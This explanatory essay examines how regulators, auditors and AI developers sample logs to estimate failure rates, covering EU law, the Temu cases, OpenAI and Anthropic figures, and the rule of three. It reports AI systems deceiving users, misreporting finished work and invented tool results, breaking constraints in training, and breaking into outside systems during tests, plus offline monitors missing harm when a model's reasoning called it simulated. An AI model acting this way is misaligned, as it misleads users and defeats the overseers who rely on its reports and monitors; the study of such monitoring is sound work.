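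artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives two starting dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Before the EU changed the dates in July 2026, the duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The online pharmacy's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system while it handles parcels and refunds. It might become one if the company offered it as a tool for advising patients on doses.

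For most systems, Article 12 sets out the log's purposes but doesn't specify its contents. A company might record the time, model version and error code of each exchange but not the text. An auditor could learn nothing about stated doses from a random sample of those records. Such a log probably wouldn't help anyone identify risks, but the article doesn't explicitly require companies to record the text.

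The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must include the time of each use, the database, the people who verified the result and the input data that led to a match. An auditor could sample the matches to estimate how many were wrong, but not how often the system missed someone, because the operator doesn't have to keep the images that produced no match.

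Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise. This is much longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic keep API traffic by default, so an auditor who arrived in January could still check logs from September. But at a yearly audit, a company that kept logs for only six months would no longer have those from the first half of the year, so the auditor would have to draw part of her sample earlier.

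Article 72 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a sample. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. But each provider writes its own monitoring plan, and the article doesn't require a random sample or a margin of error. A provider that studied only complaints would find breaches without learning how common they were.

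Even a log of every input and output may omit the cause of a serious failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI do high-risk work together, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of system events don't capture. Suppose a log shows that a recruiter approved the AI's rejection of an applicant four seconds after receiving it. The log doesn't show whether she had already read the application or simply clicked "approve". A rule that a person must review each decision is therefore harder to audit from logs than a rule about what the system may write.

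### Reconstructing one case

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a small test of whether a company's records are usable. A regulator picks one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome, and the company must reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. Its file must contain the input, the output and any human edits, with the time of each. It must also identify the AI version and instructions in force, the sources of the key inputs, and the person responsible for review.

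Reconstructing one case is weak evidence that a company could reconstruct the rest, although the essay calls this drill a "scalable sampling instrument". A company that couldn't reconstruct 20% of its cases would pass a single random drill 80% of the time. A regulator would need to test 14 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Passing the drill also isn't evidence that the system follows its rules, because a perfect file may describe a terrible decision. The drill is still a sensible first step, because an auditor can only judge cases that the company can reconstruct.

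### Access to general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers the most powerful models. Those that sign this chapter agree to monitor these models after release and to give independent evaluators adequate free access to them.

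Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 92 it may evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Access to a model helps an evaluator find out what it can do, but doesn't include a sample of what it did for users. The evaluator would still need real conversations to estimate the model's failure rate in ordinary use.

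### What the DSA requires of an auditor

The DSA's audit duty applies to very large online platforms and search engines. It covers an AI system only if the system is part of such a service, as Grok is part of X. The company running the service pays an outside organisation to audit it each year, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024).

Article 12 of this regulation, which is unrelated to Article 12 of the AI Act, covers sampling. The auditor must choose the sample's size and method without interference from the company, and must justify both in the audit report. The auditor must also make the sample representative of the audited period, taking account of changes to the service and, where relevant, personalisation and particular groups such as minors.

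These factors work well as strata. For example, an auditor who samples minors' conversations separately can read enough of them to support a finding about minors.

But the regulation doesn't require a random draw, define "representativeness" or set a confidence percentage. The auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. In the preamble, the European Commission (2024) applies the same standard to the auditor's confidence that she has missed no misstatements.

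The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which deviations would affect her conclusion, and she can express it in words instead of numbers. Suppose one auditor reads 59 moderation decisions and another reads 3,000, both chosen at random, and neither finds an error. Both could report a "positive" conclusion, although the first can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 5%, while the second can be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%.

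The regulation also requires auditors to choose samples "with a view to minimising the detection risk", which, taken literally, would mean reading everything. It defines detection risk as the risk of missing a misstatement, meaning an omission or error in what the company reports or in the testing environment it provides. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had counted its removed posts correctly without finding out how many illegal posts it had left up. To find that out, she would need a different sample, drawn from the posts that remained.

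Auditors must test the company's internal controls and analyse whether it complies with each obligation, but they have to test compliance itself only if they have reasonable doubts or think such tests necessary. A positive conclusion may therefore be based more on the company's procedures than on a sample of its decisions, as with management-system certificates.

The rules for access are stronger. The company must give the auditor all the data she needs, including personal data, and access to its systems, staff and premises. The auditor must define her methods and threshold before she starts and describe any later changes, which makes it harder to relax the threshold after a disappointing result. If she can't reach reasonable assurance, she must explain why.

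The vagueness about numbers was partly deliberate. The European Commission said in its memorandum on the rules that it wanted rigour from the start, but also enough flexibility for good practices to develop. That was a reasonable choice for a new kind of audit covering marketplaces, social networks and search engines. But it means readers can't compare two positive conclusions without studying how each auditor drew the sample.

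### From test purchases to a €200 million fine

The Commission can also investigate a platform itself. Its evidence against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, included test purchases. These are samples of products rather than AI logs, but they involve the same inference from a few examined items to a whole operation.

An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu for the European Commission without revealing its purpose. In July 2025, the Commission concluded from these purchases that shoppers were very likely to find non-compliant products on Temu (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026.

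The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, for example because small parts came off. The announcement doesn't give the number of products, the selection method or the exact failure rates. According to the news report *EU fines Temu*, the study is unpublished. Without figures, the description of the results can change when others report it. DW, the German broadcaster, reported a "very high percentage" of unsafe toys, although the Commission had written only "high".

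Outsiders therefore can't calculate a margin of error, or tell whether the testers chose chargers at random or picked ones that looked dangerous. The results also can't be applied to everything on Temu, because chargers and baby toys are riskier than products like notebooks.

The Commission fined Temu because its 2024 risk assessment was poor, not because it exceeded some permitted rate of illegal products. The assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service, which the Commission could establish just by reading it. The Commission also found that Temu had not properly examined how its recommendations and influencer promotions might spread illegal products.

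The test purchases supported a second criticism, that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal items. The Commission also had data from customs and market-surveillance authorities, which showed high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested. Authorities often select suspicious goods for inspection, so the rate across the whole platform may be lower. But shoppers can be "very likely to encounter" illegal items even if few listings are illegal. If 2% of listings were illegal, a shopper who looked at 100 random listings would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one illegal item.

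Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment and didn't reflect its current systems. Temu has a fair point that the evidence is limited in what it shows about the company in 2026, but this doesn't justify the 2024 assessment.

A sample can be described briefly. Euroconsumers, a consumer group, bought 81 randomly chosen products from Temu, split equally between children's products, electronics and jewellery, and had accredited laboratories test them. Readers can calculate from this that the results for each category are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points if half of the 27 products fail.

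### The second Temu case

On 17 November 2026 the Commission reached another preliminary finding, this time about what Temu does to reduce its risks. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the criticisms. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it gets. It has identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but doesn't prioritise them in physical checks. It also hasn't increased inspections as the number of listings has grown.

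The last criticism makes sense because inspections serve to remove dangerous products as well as to estimate a failure rate. If listings double and inspections don't, Temu catches a smaller share of the dangerous products. Its estimate of the failure rate would be about as precise as before, because the precision of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population. The same distinction applies to AI companies. Reading 3,000 conversations a month may be enough to measure how often an assistant states a dose, however fast the service grows, but it will protect almost none of the customers who receive one.

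The Commission found that Temu penalizes individual stores, although one trader can run several and keep selling through the others. A count of offending stores would therefore not show how many traders were responsible.

These findings are preliminary and Temu can still respond. Separately, Fakti.bg's *EC* reports that on 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy some of the violations. Temu has four months to carry it out, and an independent auditor must check the work. To show that dangerous products have become rarer, the auditor would need to repeat the original purchases using the same categories and selection method, or draw new random samples before and after the changes. With a different method, the auditor couldn't tell whether a drop came from Temu's changes or from the way the products were picked.

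### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. As passed, the Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, and it has no rule for sampling logs. Incident reports can prove that breaches happened, but they aren't enough on their own to work out how often breaches happen.

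*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring AI systems after release. It drew on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do after finding an anomaly.

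One participant considered it extremely important to measure and record the uncertainty in monitoring results, and complained that people ignore this uncertainty. This matters for any law that relies on monitoring, because no one can tell from a flag rate whether a company met a limit without knowing the monitor's error rates.

The NIST publication describes problems and doesn't set rules. It found relatively little material on monitoring for compliance. The challenges people raised on that topic were mostly about what to monitor, and less about how. A company usually has to decide what to monitor before it can design a sample, because "complies with the law" isn't something a reviewer can look for in a conversation.

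### Should the law fix the sample?

The best argument for detailed rules is that vague ones let a company choose whichever sample size, period and definition of a breach make it look good. Two companies with the same failure rate may then publish very different results, and customers will prefer the one that checked less carefully. Fixed rules could also help the companies. The law firm Slaughter and May observes that the DSA's non-prescriptive wording gives the Commission room to develop its approach but leaves platforms with significant uncertainty about what it expects.

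The opposing argument is that a single rule can't suit every system. Rao and colleagues report that how a system is monitored depends heavily on what it is used for, and that practitioners doubt whether today's standards will still be adequate in a year. A rule written for chatbots, such as "read 3,000 conversations", would fit an AI agent badly if one run contained thousands of actions. Companies might also treat the legal minimum as sufficient, even where the harm was severe enough to justify far more.

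Privacy is a more serious objection, because people who read the sample see private conversations. Even with names removed, the times and details of a person's activities can identify them. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that its promises to business customers may block sharing too. A law could let auditors read conversations on the company's premises, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Exempting every customer who objected would leave a gap in the sample's coverage.

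The work an audit takes depends mostly on the limit that the law sets. To be 95% confident that a breach rate is below 0.1%, an auditor must read about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no breach. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours. A limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 conversations and 2,500 hours. A large developer could easily manage either, but the second would be a heavy burden for a small company, which would need a sample of the same size.

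Most of these objections apply to a fixed number and are much weaker against a fixed method. A law could require the auditor to draw the sample at random after the period ends, and to report the frame, the known coverage gap, the unit, the monitor's error rates and the confidence bound. These requirements would be the same for chatbots and agents. Regulators could then set a tolerable rate for each kind of harm, which would determine the sample size. The DSA regulation already includes part of this approach, since it bans interference and requires the sample to be justified. Requiring publication of the confidence bound would be a small addition, and would let readers distinguish an auditor who read 59 decisions from one who read 3,000.

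## What do AI developers report from their own sampled logs?

AI laws leave most decisions about a sample to the company or its auditor, and developers have even more freedom with the figures they choose to publish. OpenAI has published rates from ChatGPT conversations, while Anthropic has published summaries of Claude conversations and rates from training runs. Most of these figures omit something a reader would need to check them, such as the sample size or the monitor's error rates. Anthropic has also searched its logs for break-ins at real organisations, and its first search missed one.

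### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's October 2025 post estimating how many users show signs of psychosis or emotional attachment also covers suicide. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so small percentages represent large numbers of people.

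| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The population is everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, and the units are users and messages. OpenAI doesn't describe the sampling frame or give a sample size, a confidence interval or the monitor's error rates. Of the two suicide figures, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

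OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that its estimates may "change materially". Because of rounding, a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. False alarms from the monitor matter more than rounding. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, but does not say whether it subtracted them from the published rates. False alarms on one ordinary message in 10,000 would account for the entire 0.01% reported for psychosis or mania.

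OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65% in recent traffic. It doesn't report the share itself, which a reader needs to judge compliance. The share could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Two other figures for the same update come from tests. In one, an automated grader found that the share of bad replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations fell from 73% to 8%. In the other, clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found only 39% fewer bad replies. The three results don't contradict each other, because they use different conversations, graders and starting points, but a company could quote whichever it preferred. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

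The 8% comes from test conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, so it doesn't measure the share of distressed users who get a bad reply. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic.

### How often ChatGPT deceives its users

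*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and nine other OpenAI researchers (2026), reports rates of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, several of them forms of deception, in about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5. About 700,000 of those conversations were with GPT-5.4 and took place between 12 and 26 March 2026.

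The researchers sampled only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on the Enterprise plan, API traffic, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. If people attach files mainly for serious work, the rate of misreported work may well be different in those conversations.

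The unit is the last reply in each conversation the researchers examined. The monitor is GPT-5 itself, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. Here are some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
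| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misreporting or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The first four behaviours add up to about 1% of GPT-5.4's replies, or less if some replies fell into more than one category. Sampling error is small for rates this high. If all 700,000 conversations contributed to the first figure, its 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 13 per 100,000.

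The monitor's mistakes could matter far more. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, but they give no sensitivity or specificity, and they describe the published rates as coming from fixed procedures that may be imperfect. They also warn that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning. If a later model were just as deceptive but stopped writing in its reasoning that a claim was untrue, the measured rate of deception would fall.

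A rate from two weeks in March may also be a poor guide to the rate in the summer. For the earlier models, the researchers found that rates often changed more from week to week within one model's deployment than when a new model arrived. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those periods, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from users.

### Can a developer forecast these rates?

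The forecasts in the table come from testing a new model on old conversations. The researchers drew user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic and cut each conversation off after that message. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and GPT-5 grade it. The forecast for each category was its share of the replies. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers graded its real conversations the same way.

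This avoids two weaknesses of ordinary tests, because the messages come from real users in roughly the proportions that the new model will receive, and the model rarely has any reason to suspect a test. When the researchers asked a language model to spot tests, it flagged about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

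The method is good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some forbidden content, such as hate speech, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them, while OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts predicted seven.

The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between the simulation's forecast rates and the observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others and almost any sensible forecast will get that ordering right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

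The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, but the results didn't support it. Under their scoring rule, the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It came closer to the observed rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. Its advantage on the larger changes is somewhat reassuring, because a forecast of no change gives no warning of them, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change. Inventing tool results became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, which the simulation forecast almost exactly. Using the browser as a calculator increased by about as much, but the simulation forecast that it would nearly disappear.

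The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded. To check this, they repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked, and the large errors mostly remained. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

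The test was also fairer than most companies' checks on their own methods. The researchers submitted forecasts before the release, revised them afterwards when they had improved the simulation, and froze the revised ones before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. They corrected the error and reported the worse result.

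Still, the same graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If a grader missed half of all invented tool results, the forecast and the observed rate would agree, but both would be half the true rate.

The paper also reports that an automated audit of the GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no such kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a retrospective test, the audit detected the calculator trick in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which the trick first appeared, but the trick was fairly common by then.

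Coding agents are harder to simulate because what an agent does next depends on files, programs and websites. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff, drawn at random from those for which they had the complete code. They had a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses. When a third model had to pick the real run out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, that figure fell to 11.6%. The paper includes forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave when staff used it, but no observed rates to compare with them.

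OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company has begun using such simulations before releases, alongside its other tests. If OpenAI publishes the forecasts each time, readers can judge the method on more than one blinded trial.

### What summaries of Claude's conversations leave out

Anthropic designed its main tool for studying ordinary use, Anthropic Insights, so that no person reads the conversations. Claude reads a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user was working on. The software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-form answers, and Claude describes each group. Researchers receive the descriptions and the counts.

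Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions in 2026. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic drew all three samples from a period in April and May 2026. The samples covered individual users on free and paid plans but excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who used the API. An assistant like the online pharmacy's would therefore have been excluded.

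The tool drops any group with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts. This protects privacy, because a small group might identify one person, but it also removes rare failures from the results. Suppose the pharmacy ran a similar tool on 250,000 conversations with a minimum of 50 per group. If the assistant stated a dose in 40 of them, the tool would drop that group, and a reader might conclude that the assistant never stated a dose. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after a privacy test, so future results will also omit behaviour that is somewhat more common.

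Anthropic's staff also removed or edited some groups by hand, including ones that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The removed or edited groups held between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, and Anthropic gave the researchers a brief reason for each change. This is defensible because publishing such descriptions could help people misuse Claude, but it leaves the results least complete where safeguards failed.

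Other features of the tool can make Claude look worse than it is. If Claude is asked what went wrong in a conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find some fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. The instructions for naming groups also encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, and Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes assumes the worst in these descriptions. The size of a group is therefore a poor estimate of a breach rate. It would be better to ask a yes-or-no question about a precisely defined breach and have people check a random sample of the answers, though this check conflicts with the rule that nobody reads the conversations.

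### Misbehaviour in Claude's training

Anthropic has published rates for some rarer and more worrying behaviour, but they come from training rather than use. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for success, with each attempt called an episode. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that classifiers had flagged mild "biased reasoning", in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it, in 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

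A more serious behaviour was much rarer. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive, such as guessing large numbers of passwords, and justified it on the grounds that the website wasn't real. Anthropic made this estimate by stratified sampling, labelling a sample of episodes from the relevant families of tasks and weighting the results by each family's size. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Among the computer and website tasks where Anthropic looked for the behaviour, it was 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14% late in training.

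In the training tasks, Mythos 5 was right that the websites were imitations. Anthropic also built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of those runs. But a program was deliberately trying to provoke this behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The 0.025% and 82% figures describe related behaviour by the same model, but neither estimates what customers would see.

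### Three break-ins, then a fourth

Log review is easier to judge when we know what it should have found. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes the break-ins behind the earlier rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By the next day Anthropic had found all three incidents, the earliest from April.

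The evidence had therefore been in the logs for up to three months, and it took about a day to find once somebody searched for it. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, believed the test machines had no internet access, so neither was watching for it. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

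In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The July search had missed it because the sampling frame was incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked some of them. Staff found the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Readers could not have told from the July count of 141,006 runs that any were missing.

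Anthropic then searched much more widely.

| | July search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Source | Hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | All transcripts from its red team, many other tests, training environments and logs of agents' helpers |
| Method | Selection by an AI agent, then review | Filter for signs of internet access, then review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged |
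| Result | Three incidents in six runs | The four known incidents, in seven runs, and no others as severe |

For an event this rare, a filter is far better than a random draw. If the 481 million transcripts contain seven such runs, a random sample of 9.2 million would have only about a 13% chance of including one, whereas the filter led to all four incidents. The rates are one run in about 23,500 for the July search and one in about 69 million for the wider one, but like the figure of one in 47,000, they are nearly meaningless because they depend on the choice of denominator.

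Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the wider search works, because a search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Any hidden incidents may also be harder to find than the known ones, for example because the log of the connection is missing.

The reviewer of the flagged transcripts can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which read logs after the event, on the first three incidents. It would probably have missed the worst of them, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning visible and about half with it hidden. With Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor raised a flag only when the log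 included the model's own remarks about the harm it had done. A company could reduce both problems by running its monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, but this would produce more false alarms.

People can misread a log too. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September after experiments in which Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

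### Who has checked the figures?

OpenAI doesn't release the conversations behind its rates, so outsiders can't recount them, but they can use WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gathered by offering people free use of ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that 95% of the rates measured on WildChat were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real ones, a factor of about 11. Outsiders could therefore detect a published rate that is wildly wrong, but not one that a company understated by half. So far, the comparison between WildChat and real traffic has come only from OpenAI.

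Anthropic has given outsiders more access, but they mostly haven't examined whether its rates are accurate. A laboratory at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed. The Stanford, Oxford and METR teams chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check Claude's answers against them.

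METR's investigation of the four break-ins should go further, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. It has already helped, since Anthropic was preparing the material when it discovered that a set of runs was missing.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. When METR wrote this in March, no one had yet read the logs of the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. That break-in happened in a test, without the usual safeguards, so METR's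 statement about public use was still correct. But "no major incidents" can only mean that no one has found any, so its value as evidence depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

Members of Congress have had less success than METR in getting access. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs the office had asked for. It said the company also hadn't disclosed how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised computing environment.

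## Can a clean sample rule out a rare, catastrophic failure?

The best result a team can get from a sample of logs is no breaches. Even then, the sample can't rule out some breach rate above zero, and that rate may be far too high for very harmful failures.

### The rule of three

If a share p of conversations state a dose, n random conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the auditor's 59 payments, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

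(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

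The pharmacy team's 3,000 clean conversations put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share in which the assistant states a dose, which still allows as many as 10,000 such conversations a month. To show that the assistant states a dose in fewer than one conversation in 10 million, the team would need about 30 million clean conversations. That is three months of the pharmacy's traffic, and the assistant and its customers would have to stay the same throughout. At five minutes each, reading the conversations would take nearly 1,500 people a full year.

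A claim about September alone requires a smaller sample, because the month has a finite number of conversations, 10 million. But if only one of those conversations stated a dose, the team would still have to read 9.5 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The bound also assumes that the readers don't miss any doses. If they catch only 90% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.9n), and the required sample grows from 30 million to about 33 million.

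### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this limit decades ago. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

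Nobody can test directly for a rare, catastrophic failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Engineers would have to run it for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. A clean test that met the 95% standard would take three times as long.

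Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because testers find the frequent faults early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, fixing the first few bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. They extrapolated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the standard for flight, and that finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except a long run without failures. If the pharmacy finds that the assistant gave a dose and rewrites its instructions, it can't simply count the clean conversations from before the change together with the new ones.

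An AI service can get through trials much faster than a flight computer can. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work when a system handles few inputs in use and engineers can run it much faster than real time. They add that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For chatbot logs, this checking is nearly all of the work.

### What 271 million miles have shown

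Self-driving cars are the best test so far of whether ordinary use can supply the missing evidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers in the United States. The clean-record column applies the rule of three to miles instead of conversations.

| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Clean miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
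|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for failures during the test. It assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of showing it. Showing this for deaths would take 100 cars about 500 years of driving day and night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before selling them.

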